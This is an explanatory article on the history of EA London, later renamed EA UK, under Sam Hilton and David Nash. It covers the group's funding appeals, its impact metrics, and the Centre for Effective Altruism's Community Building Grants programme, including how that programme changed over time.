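# EA London under David Nash and the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants

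## What was EA London, and who paid for it before 2019?

EA London was the London group of the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money, time and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of its central organisations, runs the movement's conferences and supports local groups. According to CEA's *2016 Retrospective and Plans for 2017* (2016), it spent about £1.3 million in 2016 and had the equivalent of 23 full-time staff.

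A local group works on a much smaller scale. It helps people in one city who have come across these ideas to meet each other, in the hope that they will donate more, donate more effectively or change jobs. Sam Hilton, who led EA London for its first years, told the student magazine Artefact in *How effective are effective altruists?* that the group mostly ran socials, workshops and talks. Despite the similar name, EA London was separate from CEA, which did not fund the group's organiser until January 2019.

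The group became a registered charity on 7 December 2016. The Charity Commission's register entry for England and Wales, *Effective Altruism UK*, lists "Effective Altruism London" as the working name of Effective Altruism UK (charity no. 1170614). The charity is a charitable incorporated organisation, which can employ people and sign contracts in its own name. It is of the "foundation" type, in which the trustees are normally the only voting members, so people who came to the events had no formal vote. The trustees are unpaid, according to the Charity Commission. The charity's registered purpose is to educate people about charitable giving and to make charities more effective.

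It also makes grants to other organisations, so its total income is a poor guide to what the London group cost. Find that Charity, a website that compiles charity data, lists its income for the year to March 2018 as £322,883, roughly ten times what the group was then asking donors for.

### The volunteer years

Accounts of the starting date differ. *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)*, a page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates Hilton's launch of the group to March 2012. In a funding plan of October 2017, Effective Altruism London (2017) wrote that the group had launched four years earlier, and Hilton has dated the first social to April 2013. The group began as casual meetups that Hilton ran alongside a job as a policy adviser at the Treasury.

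David Nash (2015), one of the volunteers, described in *EA London Strategy Quarterly* how the group worked two or three years after it started. The volunteers had split into teams, each with a leader, for universities, workplaces, events, fundraising, careers and replies to newcomers. Two talks by the philosopher Peter Singer filled up, and active members at four universities were setting up student societies. But the workplace team never met because its leader had no time, and the event organising kept falling to the same person.

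Between 25 April and 18 July 2015, the group's membership on Meetup, an events website, rose from 271 to 423, but the number of active members rose only from 102 to 116. Volunteers were already struggling to follow up on the growing interest. The fundraising team had approached EA Ventures, a funder of new EA projects, which wanted a more specific plan but was potentially interested in paying for a coordinator for all of London.

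### Hilton's paid year

CEA's outreach arm turned down Hilton's funding request, though it thought it reasonable for other people in the movement to pay. The money came from individual donors instead. Early in 2016 Hilton asked London's effective altruists for donations, with one donor matching the others' gifts, and said the project would not go ahead on less than £25,000. In June 2016 he started a year as a full-time organiser.

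Effective Altruism London later estimated that over the year it had led 900 people to attend events, 240 of them more than once. It also counted about 175 small but significant changes in belief or behaviour, seven new sub-communities it had supported, and 12 Giving What We Can pledges. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* describes the pledge as a public commitment to give at least 10% of income until retirement to the organisations the giver believes can use it most effectively. Six other people made changes that the group judged to be as large as a pledge, bringing the total to 18 "pledge-equivalents". The group estimated the direct cost of each at around £1,500.

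That figure depends on which changes and costs one counts. The group spent £19,510 in the year, or about £1,080 for each of 18 changes. But Hilton thought that volunteers would have achieved a third of the benefit without funding. That leaves 12 changes due to the funding, at about £1,630 each, which is close to the published number. Hilton also reckoned that he gave up £15,000 of salary by working for a low wage, and including this brings the cost to nearly £2,900 per change. His rough benchmark for established EA organisations was $1,000 per pledge, against about $2,000 for London, so the group's description of itself as "slightly less effective" than those organisations looks generous.

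The year's results also fell well short of the forecast. Before it began, Hilton had predicted that the funding would produce 20 to 55 pledges and 10 to 30 significant career changes beyond what volunteers would achieve. He estimated afterwards that it had produced 8 pledges and 4 other large changes. His attendance predictions were about right. The behaviour forecasts were too high because he had based them on surveys in which people reported how much the events had affected them, and some who chose the highest score could not, when asked, name anything they had clearly done differently.

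This is a reason for caution about his claim to Artefact during the year that roughly half of those who attended career workshops changed their career path as a result. He was more careful about the community's size. The email list had about 3,000 names, but he guessed that fewer than 150 people had come to two events in the previous six months. The interviewer was not convinced that the London group was doing much original work, and thought that its mostly white membership had narrowed its view of which causes matter.

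A count of pledges leaves out some of the year's results. For example, one attendee used contacts from EA London events to help set up a parliamentary group on future generations. Hilton concluded overall that the year had not made a strong case for or against paying full-time organisers in cities.

### The plan for 2018

Hilton returned to the civil service and became a trustee. On 28 October 2017, he, Nash and Holly Morgan asked donors to fund another year with a different focus. Morgan had helped to found the group and had once run the giving charity The Life You Can Save. They proposed that Effective Altruism London do less to bring in newcomers and prompt immediate donations. It would spend 80–90% of its effort on people who already knew about EA and were open to changing their plans, helping them to start "high-impact careers and groups". They based this plan on the paid year, when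 much of the benefit that the organisers could trace had come from introducing people to each other.

Two part-time directors would share the work. Nash, as Community Director, would work three days a week and try to raise attendance at events. A Strategy Director would work four days, review the plans and give extra time to the most promising people and projects. Morgan was the proposed candidate for the strategy post, but the charity advertised it openly because Morgan had been a trustee.

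| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Community Director | £21,500 pro rata, 3 days a week | £12,625 |
| Strategy Director | £21,000 pro rata, 4 days a week | £16,441 |
| Events, insurance, subscriptions | previous year's expenses × 1.4 | £2,310 |
| Contingency | 5% | £1,569 |
| Total | | £32,945 |

Nash's £21,500 salary was pro rata, so he was paid three fifths of that rate for the fifty weeks from 15 January to the end of 2018, plus £219 in pension contributions. Together the two posts came to 1.4 person-years.

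The organisers also told donors how their plans would depend on the amount raised. Above £35,000, they would turn donations away or pass them on to other organisations, because they were not confident they could spend more well. With more than £25,000, they would hire both Nash and the Strategy Director, though perhaps the Strategy Director for only six months. With between £15,001 and £25,000, they would keep only Nash, at three days a week for 12 to 18 months. With £15,000 or less, Nash would work two days a week for as long as the money lasted. They gave priority to Nash's post, so a shortfall would mean less strategy work, fewer new projects and less support for individuals.

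### Counting the people who come back

Nash's job was meant to maximise the number of repeat attendances at focused events. These were events for people already committed to doing good, on how to increase their impact in a particular area such as software development or personal productivity. One-to-one meetings counted, as did events hosted by others if EA London had sent people there or helped the host.

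The score is total attendances minus unique attendees. If three focused events draw 10, 8 and 6 people, and 15 different people attend in all, the score is 24 − 15 = 9. The idea is that a person who returns probably got something out of the last visit, so each return counts as one time the group was useful. A talk that draws 15 strangers who never come back scores zero, even if one of them changes career because of it. Return visits also count the same whether someone comes for the company or is finding a better job. This was EA London's own metric, and CEA later set a different one for the groups it paid.

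Effective Altruism London also planned to use three other measures. It would collect case studies, intended as its main evidence, and count new groups and projects. It would also count "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", a unit from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that gives more weight to career changes likely to do more good. Hilton made the forecasts by starting from the previous year's results and adjusting them largely by intuition, with some estimates from Morgan. Each forecast has an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true figure four times out of five.

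| Forecast for 2018, if fully funded | Central estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat attendances at focused events | 390 | 130–650 |
| New groups or high-impact projects | 10 | 3–18 |
| Impact-adjusted significant plan changes | 110 | 40–190 |
| of which Giving What We Can pledges | 13 | 7–20 |

After the previous year's misses, it was honest of the group to give wide ranges, but they also made the plan hard to fail. Either 130 or 650 repeat attendances would have counted as within expectations. The group also forecast 13 pledges, which it valued at about £55,000 for top charities, more than its whole budget. That forecast is odd because the group had counted 12 in a year when pledges were more central to its work, and it now planned to ask attendees less often whether they would change their behaviour.

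### Reasons to say no

The plan has a long section on why a donor might refuse, which is unusual for a fundraising document. Effective Altruism London conceded that local groups rarely have enough evidence of impact to justify substantial funding. Such a group does no good directly, but helps people who may then do some. Much of what Nash and Morgan proposed was a further step removed, such as helping members persuade their colleagues at work. Each step adds uncertainty, and a group in one city has fewer people to gather evidence from than an online project.

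Another worry was diminishing returns. A monthly social takes little effort and may provide most of a group's benefit, so a few volunteer hours a week might be enough. Hilton estimated that volunteers would have produced a third of the paid year's benefit. If he was right, the salary paid for the other two-thirds, and the first third would have cost almost nothing. But he based the estimate on the number and size of events in earlier years, and nobody had a comparable city without a paid organiser to check it against.

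The organisers also raised the possibility that the staff might do more good elsewhere, and that donors might be giving because they were friends with the people asking. The plan might spread its help too thinly instead of backing the few most promising members, and busy young professionals might do better to focus on their jobs than to start side projects. The organisers also worried about an "echo chamber" in a movement that was about 70% male and 80–90% under 35. Artefact's interviewer had made a similar complaint.

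They argued for paying staff anyway, partly because London has important institutions in politics, finance and science and already had one of the largest concentrations of effective altruists anywhere. They also thought it plausible that meeting in person keeps people motivated better than anything online, and that a well-run event can put the right two people in touch faster. They believed the movement's main shortage was of people working on its top problems, which introductions and career advice might ease. In the longer run, they hoped the group would become an incubator for new EA organisations. Very little of this had been measured, but they could point to a handful of traceable introductions and a charity already set up to employ someone.

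They could also point to Nash, who by October 2017 had volunteered for three years and had, in Hilton's words, "essentially been running EA London for the past 5 months". He did this three days a week, funded by what remained of the first year's money. His background was in mathematics and statistics, and the Foresight Institute's short profile, *David Nash*, lists eight years in telecoms operations, where he built automated systems. He wanted to move from data analysis into community or coaching work, so the organisers thought the job would not keep him from anything more valuable.

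The appeal raised enough to employ both Nash and Morgan part-time, according to the EA Forum page, and the donations funded EA London throughout 2018.

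## How did the Community Building Grants work, and what did organisers have to report?

While donations were keeping EA London going in 2018, CEA was starting to pay local organisers itself. It explained why that February in *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018). CEA argued that local groups are the only way for members of the movement to meet regularly in person. Like EA London's organisers, it thought that meeting regularly keeps people motivated. It added that people who see each other regularly share information that nobody would think to ask for, and that the groups bring in newcomers.

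CEA believed that some of the larger, established groups did much more good than the average one, though it gave no figures. Before the Community Building Grants, it and other organisations had mostly helped to start new groups or given a little support to many. The grants were an experiment in giving a few groups much more support. The movement had more money than before but still lacked skilled people to work on its priority problems, and CEA hoped to get more of them by paying organisers.

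CEA had considered similar plans before and dropped them. It doubted that many groups could attract enough regulars, and did not know whether a good organiser would do more good in another job. It also worried that paying organisers would further entrench existing groups. People rarely start a rival once a city has a stable group, so the first group can prevent a better one from forming later.

By 2018 the movement had grown, and the work of some groups had impressed CEA. CEA's answer to the entrenchment problem was weaker. It would tell organisers that the grant was an experiment, partly to find out whether they should keep doing the work full-time. This might make a grant easier to end, but it would not produce a competing group, and in London the money went to the existing group.

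### Terms and selection

Individuals and groups could apply for between $5,000 and $100,000 to cover three months to a year. The default for a full-time organiser was $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. For comparison, the full-time rate for Nash's post in 2018 was worth about $30,000.

CEA normally paid the grants in quarterly instalments. Organisers had to send a brief report each quarter with an itemised list of spending, check in with CEA periodically, and write a full report at the end. CEA did not employ the organisers, and it could stop paying if they departed from the agreed terms.

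Harri Besceli, who ran the programme, interviewed the shortlisted applicants. CEA scored each application on the applicant's general ability, their understanding of EA and community building, and the group's potential. It weighted the three scores equally but did not base its decision on the total alone. CEA wanted organisers it would be excited to see copied ten or a hundred times, a test inspired by the start-up investor Y Combinator. In judging a group, it cared more about the core members' commitment than about attendance or membership. EA London had just made repeat attendance its main target.

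CEA (2018) reported in October that it had made 22 grant offers, worth $623,000. Eighteen were to pay people to work on their group, and four were for projects or general expenses. The total was well above what CEA had planned, because the applicants were better than expected and because CEA now thought the risk of indirect harm was smaller. It did not explain why its view of the risk had changed.

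EA London was one of the eighteen, with funding for two part-time organisers for twelve months. In its announcement, CEA gave the staffing and length of each grant but not the amount. If both organisers worked half-time, London's grant would have been roughly $47,000 at the round's average cost per month of full-time work. This estimate is rough because pay differed between countries and the average includes the four grants for projects and expenses.

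The organisers worked largely independently. CEA offered them regular calls, a private Slack channel and a retreat in September 2018.

### What counted as success

For the first year, CEA's main measure was how many group members got at least as far as an interview for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. In later years it would count members who went on to work in those areas. Interviews come sooner than jobs, so CEA could count them within a year. But the interview count did not separate members whom the group had influenced from those who would have applied anyway.

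CEA based its list of eligible roles on 80,000 Hours' "priority paths", with some additions. It kept the list fairly short because it thought removing roles later would be worse than adding them. Groups could submit other results, such as donations they had influenced or help to other groups, and CEA would judge these case by case. To have their funding renewed, organisers also had to follow CEA's guiding principles and represent the movement well.

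A group with two members interviewed for eligible internships would score two on the main measure, while a group that persuaded ten people to give away a tenth of their income would score zero and have to argue for its results separately.

CEA foresaw several ways this measure could distort an organiser's work. Organisers might push people to apply for jobs that did not suit them, or steer them towards the area where they were most likely to succeed instead of the one where they could do most good. They might turn to large-scale outreach, which CEA considered potentially harmful, to find more applicants. They would have less reason to help other groups or encourage careful thinking in their own. They might also come to believe that career changes mattered most and stop questioning the measure.

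CEA hoped to prevent this by crediting other results afterwards and by stressing the duty to represent EA well. But both safeguards depended on CEA's later judgement, so an organiser planning the year could not know how much other work would count.

CEA imagined that within a few years there might be the equivalent of 50 full-time local organisers, with more than 100 group members a year going into high-priority positions, or about two per organiser. At the default grant of $45,000, that works out to about $22,500 for each person taking such a position, not counting the five support staff CEA also had in mind.

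One commenter on the EA Forum objected that the list favoured causes concerned with the far future. He read the priority paths as work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), jobs at EA organisations, and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate. On that reading, someone who moved into global poverty, animal welfare, mental health or climate change would not count, though 54% of respondents to the latest survey of the movement had chosen one of those four as the top cause. He thought CEA would be rewarding groups for accepting its view on a question members disagreed about, and that this could split the movement.

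CEA replied that it had never meant to count only the priority paths. It had first planned to include jobs at any organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement, or GiveWell, which recommends charities. It then decided this was too broad, and planned instead to count anyone working for an organisation on 80,000 Hours' job board, which included global poverty and animal welfare organisations, and to consider other cases individually. This answered much of the objection about poverty and animals, but less clearly the objection about mental health and climate change. Most groups had therefore started their grant year while CEA was still deciding which jobs would count.

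Another commenter pointed out that internships and graduate programmes suit young people. CEA agreed that younger members were more likely to change careers, but replied that some senior jobs would also count. The first-year measure still suited a student society better than a city group like EA London, where many members already had careers. CEA chose the measures itself but let grant recipients comment on the proposed evaluation.

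### From a count to case-by-case judgement

CEA opened a smaller round on 31 January 2019, with less than three weeks to apply and a budget cap of $150,000. It then made ten grants worth $463,000, according to *CEA Update June 2019* (2019). CEA later explained that the cap applied only to new grants, not renewals, but the announcement had not said so, which may have discouraged some groups from applying. CEA also paid some of the grants later than it had promised.

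In October, CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) announced a higher bar for new applicants. CEA expected to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants by the end of the year. It had raised slightly less money than expected, wanted larger reserves, and did not want to limit its next chief executive's options. It also believed that its grants so far had varied widely in impact, and wanted to concentrate on the best opportunities.

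CEA replaced fixed deadlines with rolling applications. An applicant would first send an expression of interest and get early comments, and the full process would then take 8 to 12 weeks. CEA would also adapt its assessment to different kinds of groups, such as those in countries where EA was newer.

By then CEA had changed how it judged results. Besceli wrote on the EA Forum that he mainly looked for members with large opportunities to do good that their group had strongly influenced. He also considered the group's projects, the scale of its activities and how welcoming it was. This came closer to measuring counterfactual benefit than counting interviews did, but it replaced a number that outsiders could check with a judgement about people's futures. Besceli added that CEA had assessed each group against its criteria but had not yet explicitly compared groups with each other. So there was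 a fairly weak basis for the claim that impact varied widely, which was one of the reasons for the higher bar.

Besides quarterly reports, groups seeking renewal had to produce a survey of their members, case studies, an overview of the membership and a general report, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review Appendix*. CEA also held a call with every applicant and often consulted outside advisers or other community members. Besceli spent around 5 to 15 hours evaluating each application, and at least one colleague reviewed the evaluation.

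| CEA's grants in 2019 | Groups or projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New | 11 | $229,270 |
| Renewed | 10 | $625,067 |
| Exit, for those losing their funding | 5 | $20,625 |
| Total | | $874,962 |

Renewals received 71% of the money. Existing groups had an advantage, as CEA had feared in 2018, although the five exit grants show that CEA was willing to drop some of them.

To illustrate the programme's impact, CEA identified 25 people it expected to have significant opportunities to do good, and whose groups had significantly influenced their ability to take them. Around half had already taken roles, including internships, at EA-aligned organisations or at organisations they had chosen for EA reasons, and CEA thought the others were likely to do so within a few years. CEA had not investigated the cases thoroughly, and 25 was not meant as a full count, so dividing the budget by 25 would not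 give a cost per person. Nearly two years after launching the grants, CEA was still deciding which outcomes to use to assess them.

Outside funders faced the same difficulty. In August 2019 the EA Meta Fund, which supports projects that build up the movement, gave the programme $120,000. EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019), the report on that round of grants, says that it was often hard to credit results to any one organisation. The fund's managers had no clear performance indicators to use across community projects, so much depended on subjective views of the team. They concluded that CEA was best placed to make such decisions and referred their most promising community-building applicants to it. The grant therefore reflected trust in CEA's judgement more than an independent assessment of its results.

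A month later CEA received a much larger sum, $1,755,921, listed as Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*. As the title indicates, only part of it was for local groups.

### The missing evaluation

CEA had said it would evaluate the first grants before deciding whether to expand the programme, and expected to do so around August 2019. In July, Katie Glass, then CEA's head of groups, said in *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants* (2019) that a deeper review should be ready by the end of the year. In November, CEA announced that it did not plan to publish an impact evaluation before the end of 2020. It had done some initial work but was giving priority to fundraising, assessing grants and developing a strategy, and both the evaluation and the write-up had turned out to be more work than expected.

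CEA blamed some of its problems on having made too many grants in 2018. Staff then spent much of their time on renewals, which left less time for support and strategy. An independent critic who reviewed CEA's record in 2022 found that it had still not published an assessment of the grants. Without one, donors had to rely largely on the successes CEA selected.

CEA's *Mistakes we've made* acknowledges that there was also less money than CEA had led people to expect. CEA had announced a combined budget of $3.7 million for these grants and a separate programme, EA Grants. Its later figures for 2018 were $688,875 for community building and probably no more than $1 million for EA Grants. Critics worried that other funders wouldn't support local groups because those funders believed CEA was already paying for all the good ones.

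### Where the money went

In late 2019 an anonymous critic, who disclosed having been turned down by at least one of the funders, published an analysis of where community-building money had gone. According to the analysis, European groups made up 43% of EA groups but received about 90% of the staff time paid for by the Community Building Grants. Groups in Oxford, Cambridge and London received 24%, including 3.4% for London. These figures are for staff time because CEA had not published what each group received.

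The critic suspected that CEA relied too much on people it already knew. CEA had advertised the first round on the EA Forum and in a Facebook group for organisers, but not in the movement's newsletter or its main Facebook group. Joan Gass, CEA's managing director, replied that EA Oxford and EA London had seemed especially strong, particularly in how many of their members had taken priority jobs. She also published CEA's acceptance rates, which were 80% for applications from the UK, 60% for the rest of Europe, and 80% for the United States outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

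The rates suggest that CEA did not simply favour European applicants. The imbalance came mostly from who applied and how much they asked for, since Europe had more national groups with several staff. But personal networks may still have had an influence. Besceli had already spoken to about half of the applicants, and CEA accepted 70% of those compared with 50% of the rest. Gass suggested that people who had talked to him might have had a better idea of whether they suited the programme. She acknowledged that CEA's networks had probably influenced who applied in the first round, and Besceli said that CEA did not understand well why applications were so unevenly spread.

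### Fewer groups, then less support

CEA stopped taking new applications in August 2020 and said it expected to reopen around January 2021. It did not announce the delay until March, which disappointed several group leaders. Many organisers who already had grants had also expected more coaching and professional development than CEA's small staff could provide.

In May 2021 CEA narrowed the programme to selected universities and 16 cities and countries. It chose the cities and countries with the most highly engaged members, including London, where EA London already had a grant. CEA would judge groups on the organiser's past work and plans, how engaged or promising the members were, and how likely the group was to produce more such people. It asked the EA Infrastructure Fund, the new name of the Meta Fund, to consider groups elsewhere. Besceli left the programme at about the same time.

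CEA announced that it would make no payments to groups from 1 June to 31 July 2025, while it separated from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures. The pause covered Community Building Grants and smaller sums for snacks, books and rooms. CEA kept reviewing applications and said it would contact organisers funded by Community Building Grants directly.

The programme now considers only renewals, not applications from new groups, according to CEA's *Community Building Grants* page. In March 2026 CEA announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (2026) that EA Funds would take over evaluating grants later that year, with the budget kept separate from the Infrastructure Fund's. CEA brought forward all of the year's evaluations to make time for the move. It did not expect the standard for funding to change.

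CEA has ended its regular check-ins with organisers and no longer produces new resources specifically for them. The organisers have taken over the Slack space and coordination calls, and people outside CEA are planning a broader event to replace the retreat. CEA acknowledged that some organisers had wanted more support, and that it might now be harder to recruit and keep good organisers. Organisers would also have less contact with the people deciding on their funding, so rejections could come as more of a surprise.

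In 2018 CEA described the grants as a promising and "scalable" way to turn money into talent. Eight years later it concluded that the programme's structure did not scale in the way its new strategy required. It had tried to write a standard playbook for groups, but the best groups worked in different ways and their impact depended heavily on who led them. CEA still thought most of the programme's value came from the grants themselves, so it kept the funding but cut the support. One commenter suspected that CEA was undervaluing encouragement and accountability because they are hard to measure.

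CEA named eleven groups with funding in 2026, including national groups in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands and city groups in New York and Washington. EA UK was not among them.

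## What did David Nash do as organiser, and how did his tenure end?

David Nash's job in 2018 was to raise repeat attendance at events, but he came to doubt that attendance was the right target. Nash (2019) explained why in *EA London Community Building Lessons Learnt*, a list of advice for other organisers. An organiser who concentrates on events has to compete with people's families, hobbies and Netflix. The members who could do the most good, or help others most, also tend to be busy at work, so a group that aims for high attendance will probably miss them.

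Nash preferred to keep such people informed through a newsletter, online subgroups, mentoring and one-to-ones, and to have them attend events only when it suited them. The 2017 score counted only second and later attendances, so someone who read every newsletter, had one useful conversation with Nash and then changed jobs would have added nothing to it.

He had also come to think that the main point of an event is for people to meet each other, more than to learn something. He thought a community holds together because its members know one another, and is weak if they know only the organiser. The member directory, a public list of people who were happy to be contacted, was meant to help members connect directly. A newcomer could use it to find someone in the same field without going through Nash. He tried the directory without much planning, as he did with questions for people joining the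 Facebook group and messages to people on LinkedIn who seemed interested in EA.

Nash learned to remove places where newcomers got a poor first impression, so EA London stopped using Meetup.com. Few of the people who joined the group there in 2015 had become active. Another organiser, whose group still used the site, asked whether it did harm or was just less convenient than Facebook. Nash replied that Meetup in its default form seemed to do more harm than good, because most people join it to find hobbies or friends. He based this on his impression as the organiser and had no figures for the harm. He thought a closed Meetup group with entry questions might work.

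Nash also advised organisers to decide early what kind of people they wanted, since a group of mostly students may put off professionals. He suggested setting clear criteria for joining some groups and events, to keep conversations focused. Such criteria are hard to reconcile with the group's worry in 2017 about becoming an echo chamber. His remedy for groupthink was to keep up contacts with other communities.

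### The 2019 strategy

At the start of 2019, Effective Altruism London (2019) adopted a new focus: "Coordinate and support people in London interested in effective altruism." It planned to spend at least 80% of its effort on this. It used "coordination" to mean connecting people to each other, to ideas and to resources in ways they would find useful. Like the 2018 plan, the new focus was aimed at people who already knew about EA.

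The group's theory, drawn from its own case studies, was that useful connections make people more likely to find better jobs and better places to donate. In 2017 the organisers put people who were thinking of leaving teaching in touch with one another, and told others about jobs. In 2018 some members gave more, or moved to a different cause, after meeting people through the group.

Larger events did not always lead to more useful connections. Some socials in 2017 drew over 70 people, many of them with little interest in altruism or effectiveness. Regulars and keen newcomers found it harder to meet people they had much to discuss with, and the organisers thought this made them less likely to come back. The group applied the same reasoning to its newsletter. Weekly clickbait emails might get more clicks, but readers who regretted clicking would stop trusting the newsletter.

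| What EA London chose not to focus on | Its reason |
|---|---|
| Raising awareness of EA | Other organisations and word of mouth did this better, and the London community was growing anyway |
| Raising attendance | Many people read about EA and contribute through their work without going to events |
| Teaching skills | People mostly learn these at work, through study or from specialists |
| Fundraising | Past attempts by other groups had usually raised little |
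| Approaching rich or influential people | Other organisations had more experience |
| Pushing members to be more dedicated | It is hard to predict who will change, and pressure can backfire |

The group therefore expected to run few or no stalls at fairs, large public events, pledge drives, skills workshops or retreats. It said this was because it would put less effort into outreach, immediate changes in behaviour and training. It gave no separate reason for dropping retreats, which had been among its ideas for 2018. The general explanation fits retreats badly, since a weekend away is an obvious way for people who already know about EA to get to know each other.

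The strategy was partly built around Nash. In 2017 Effective Altruism London gave five reasons for its focus, the last being feedback from 26 members at an open meeting. The 2019 strategy kept the first four almost unchanged but replaced the fifth with the strengths, weaknesses and skills of "our current staff, David Nash". The group did not say which skills it meant, so it is hard to tell how much they shaped the strategy. But the work it chose was mostly reading, writing and one-to-one conversations, which one person can do alone, while much of the work it dropped needs a team.

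Nash posted the strategy on the EA Forum later in the year. One commenter worried that the group's measures rewarded people for doing more standard EA things and would miss, for example, members in government who mentored each other into senior posts. Nash agreed, and said he did not often think about this. Another commenter was sceptical about cutting back on training, because people want to improve and such events attract them. Nash answered that people with experience in a subject should teach it, and that the best results of a workshop usually came from the connections people made. He had no plan to grow or hire anyone. He wanted to help new organisations in London get started and then grow independently.

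### Guesses about the London community

Much of this reasoning depended on Nash's picture of who was interested in EA in London. He described it in *Effective Altruism London Landscape* (Nash and lynn, 2019), a post written with Lynn Tan ("lynn" on the forum), who later became his co-director. They guessed that less than 10% of the Londoners who were aware of EA had any involvement with the group, but that 50% of highly engaged people did. Perhaps 100 to 200 people went to events about once a month, usually within a subgroup.

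The group had no formal membership, and Nash called the percentages "quite uncertain". The post was also revised after the pandemic began, so not all of its numbers describe 2019. Hilton had guessed during his paid year that fewer than 150 people had come to two events in six months. Monthly attendance is a stricter test, so the two guesses might suggest some growth, but both are too rough to show it.

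According to Nash, most people interested in EA expressed it through their careers, donations and reading. Some might come to an event only once every year or two, but would gladly help someone else with a career move. He concluded that most of the group's value might come from things other than attendance and online engagement. His guess that the group reached fewer than one in ten of its potential members could also support the opposite conclusion, that it had plenty of outreach left to do. Nash assumed that the people it didn't reach were either already well served or not very interested, and he had no survey to check this.

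The value he had in mind is also hard to observe. An EA Estonia organiser, who found material in London's newsletter every month for the Estonian group's own, asked Nash how he got feedback on his online work. Nash said he looked at how many people opened the emails or clicked on links, and that readers occasionally told him they valued the newsletter. These are signs that people read it, but they don't show whether anyone changed their giving or their work as a result.

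### One-to-ones, newsletters and subgroups

The group spent more time on conversations with individuals than on anything else. These were usually about careers or EA itself, and Nash could follow up by introducing the person to a mentor or pointing them to a job. The charity's trustees estimated each year how staff and volunteers had divided their time.

| Activity | Year to March 2021 | Each of the next four years |
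|---|---|---|
| One-to-one coaching | 45% | 30% |
| Newsletter, website and other communications | 20% | 15% |
| Community events | 10% | 20% |
| Support for subgroups | 10% | 10% |
| Strategy, measuring impact and administration | 10% | 15% |
| Reading existing research | 5% | 10% |

These are rough estimates that the trustees made afterwards. The split stayed exactly the same for four years, which is suspicious because the staff grew from one to two in that time. Effective Altruism UK (2023) counted more than 100 events that the group had organised or supported in a year, and Effective Altruism UK (2024) counted only 31 in the next. The share for events still stayed at 20%. The trustees probably copied the later figures from one report to the next.

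The high share for one-to-ones in the first column is due to the pandemic. Restrictions stopped EA London from holding events in person in 2020, so it moved most of them online. Effective Altruism UK (2021) thought the online events might have been less engaging, but people could join from outside London, including from abroad. There were also fewer in-person events than usual in 2021, though Effective Altruism UK (2022) reported no serious harm to the charity's work.

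The monthly newsletter covered jobs, research and events. Nash also posted monthly round-ups of the wider movement's news on the EA Forum, where the group's page lists them from November 2018 to March 2021. In the revised version of their post, Nash and lynn wrote that the mailing list had 2,200 people, about half of whom opened each issue. More than 150 people had joined the directory. The group's Slack workspace had 530 members and was busier than its Facebook group, which had 2,900.

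Volunteers ran most of the subgroups, and EA London helped them with publicity, planning and overheads. There were career groups for software and data (460 members), finance (100) and medicine, and cause groups for animal welfare (690) and biosecurity (50). Others formed around socialising, co-working, flat-sharing and Christianity. Nash thought that in about 20 homes, at least three people interested in EA lived together. Despite these membership figures, most subgroups were not very active or met only occasionally. The social group was an exception, with one to four events a week.

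Nash and lynn also listed organisations separate from the group that had links to EA and offices in London, including the AI companies Conjecture and DeepMind. These organisations rarely held public events, so they had little contact with the wider community.

### Staffing and the new name

Nash and Holly Morgan both worked part-time in 2018, and CEA's first grant to the group was for two part-time organisers. Morgan took time out to study, and in 2019 Nash became the only organiser, working full-time. He was still the charity's only London employee in the year to March 2022. From August 2020 to June 2021 the charity also employed someone for a separate project, Effective Altruism for Christians.

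Lynn Tan became co-director in 2022, and the charity then had two employees for its community work, but this ended before Nash left. Effective Altruism UK (2025) reported two employees "during the year" to March 2025, but its staff costs fell by about a third, and by June it was advertising for a director and describing itself as a one-person organisation.

EA London became EA UK in 2022, the year Tan was appointed, with a new website and newsletter from August. Nash explained why that December in *EA London rebranding to EA UK*. Only about 14% of the UK's population lived in London, Oxford and Cambridge, the three places with paid organisers. Much of what the group offered, such as one-to-ones, the newsletter and the directory, did not require people to be in the same city. People outside London could already ask for help, but might not feel they had permission to approach a London group.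 A national group could also keep in touch with people who moved, and might help people in the same town find each other and start a group.

The UK had no national group until then because its local groups existed before the idea of a national one. They had started wherever someone had the time, and CEA and other organisations already did some of what national groups do elsewhere, such as running a donation platform. EA UK would not take on student groups or act as a layer of management between CEA and other local groups. Nash saw a risk that members in the three cities would get less support, and that people elsewhere might feel neglected if most jobs and events were still in those cities.

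The group's work changed little in practice after it changed its name. Nash had said that most things would stay the same, and the trustees continued to describe staff based in London who worked "among Londoners". The hope for new local groups was mostly unfulfilled. In *EA Landscape in the UK*, last updated in August 2024, Nash and lynn (2022) wrote that they knew of few active city or regional groups beyond the three cities, and that recent attempts to start others had attracted little interest.

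### "We should shut down EA UK"

The board of Effective Altruism UK advertised for a new director on 11 June 2025 because Nash was leaving for another job. It told applicants that London had the highest concentration of effective altruists in the world and that the organisation had more than nine months of secured funding. The board set no strategy because it believed the organisation would be strongest under a director who had devised their own.

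The advertisement also mentioned "9 years of London community building experience", while according to the Foresight Institute profile, Nash ran EA UK for eight years. The nine years refer to the organisation's experience since 2016, when Hilton started as a full-time organiser. Nash had in effect been running the group for eight years, since about May 2017. CEA's grants began about a year and a half into his tenure. He now headhunts for 80,000 Hours, according to the same profile.

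Less than half a day after the advertisement appeared, Nash posted a short argument on the EA Forum under the line "We should shut down EA UK, change our mind". *DavidNash's Quick takes* (Nash, 2025) said that EA UK would likely close, even though it had money in the bank, if nobody suitable came forward with a compelling strategy. He argued that EA had done well in the UK over the past decade, which left fewer easy opportunities for a city or national group, but he did not claim that EA UK had caused this success.

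He then listed the work that others already did. CEA ran the big London conference and the student summits. At least three places offered co-working space, for over 100 people in total. CEA and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, supported student groups. Ambitious Impact, which helps people to found charities, incubated new organisations. Media outreach was mostly the responsibility of CEA and the organisations concerned. A new director would need to find a gap that nobody else was likely to fill.

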